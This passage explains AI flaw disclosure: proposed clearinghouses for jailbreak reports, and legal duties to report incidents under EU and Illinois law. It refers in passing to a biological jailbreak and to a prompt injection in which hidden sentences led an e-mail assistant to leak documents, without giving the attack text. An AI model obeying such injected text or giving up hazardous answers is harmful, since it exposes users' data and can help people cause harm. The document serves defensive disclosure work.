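In 2025, Longpre, Appel and their co-authors wanted a coordination centre to forward reports of AI flaws. FLARE-AI now does some of that forwarding, and CERT/CC can do some of the remaining work, such as checking reports and negotiating publication dates. Nobody has yet set up a centre that does all of this for every type of AI flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would have more power over severity ratings and publication. It would accept reports all year from people with verified identities, and rate each report's severity on a standard scale with help from specialists. It would then warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward and release statistics on each developer's jailbreaks.

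The clearinghouse doesn't exist yet, but if it did, the finder of the biological jailbreak that works on two companies' models would send only one report. Both companies would get the same severity rating, and neither could stop her from warning the other. But the clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which would make it a tempting target for thieves. Participating developers would also fund the rewards, so it would need rules to stop them from withdrawing money after an unwelcome rating.

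The US government is planning its own clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Anthropic has promised to take part, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to let them test the new safeguards. These are the company's own commitments, and it decides which jailbreaks are "significant" enough to report.

### Legal duties to report

Most of this sharing is voluntary, but some laws require companies to tell the authorities about serious problems. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes such incident reporting from information sharing between companies. Incident reports usually go one way, from a company to a regulator, within a fixed time after something has gone wrong. A researcher who finds a flaw before anyone has exploited it may therefore trigger no legal duty to report it.

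According to *Policy Pulse*, the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers of software and connected devices must report when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, or when a severe incident affects its security. For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

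Suppose the e-mail assistant is part of an app sold in Europe. The researcher's 100 trials on her own accounts wouldn't trigger the reporting deadlines, because she isn't a malicious attacker. But if the vendor searched its logs at 9 a.m. on Monday and found that a criminal had used the same sentences to steal documents, its early warning would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the assistant ran only on a website, the vendor's duty would be less clear, because the act doesn't cover every online service. It's also unclear whether jailbreaks must be reported, because someone who tricks a chatbot in his own session hasn't broken into anyone else's system, even if the answer helps him hurt people later.

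Other laws focus on harm from AI more generally. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a law requiring AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to report every jailbreak that researchers send them.

These duties fall on companies, so the researcher doesn't have to file the reports herself. The reports go to the authorities, and users may not learn the details. If she finds signs that criminals are already using her attack, such as the same hidden sentences on a forum, she can help the vendor meet its deadlines by putting that evidence at the top of her report to the vendor, because it may start the 24-hour deadline.
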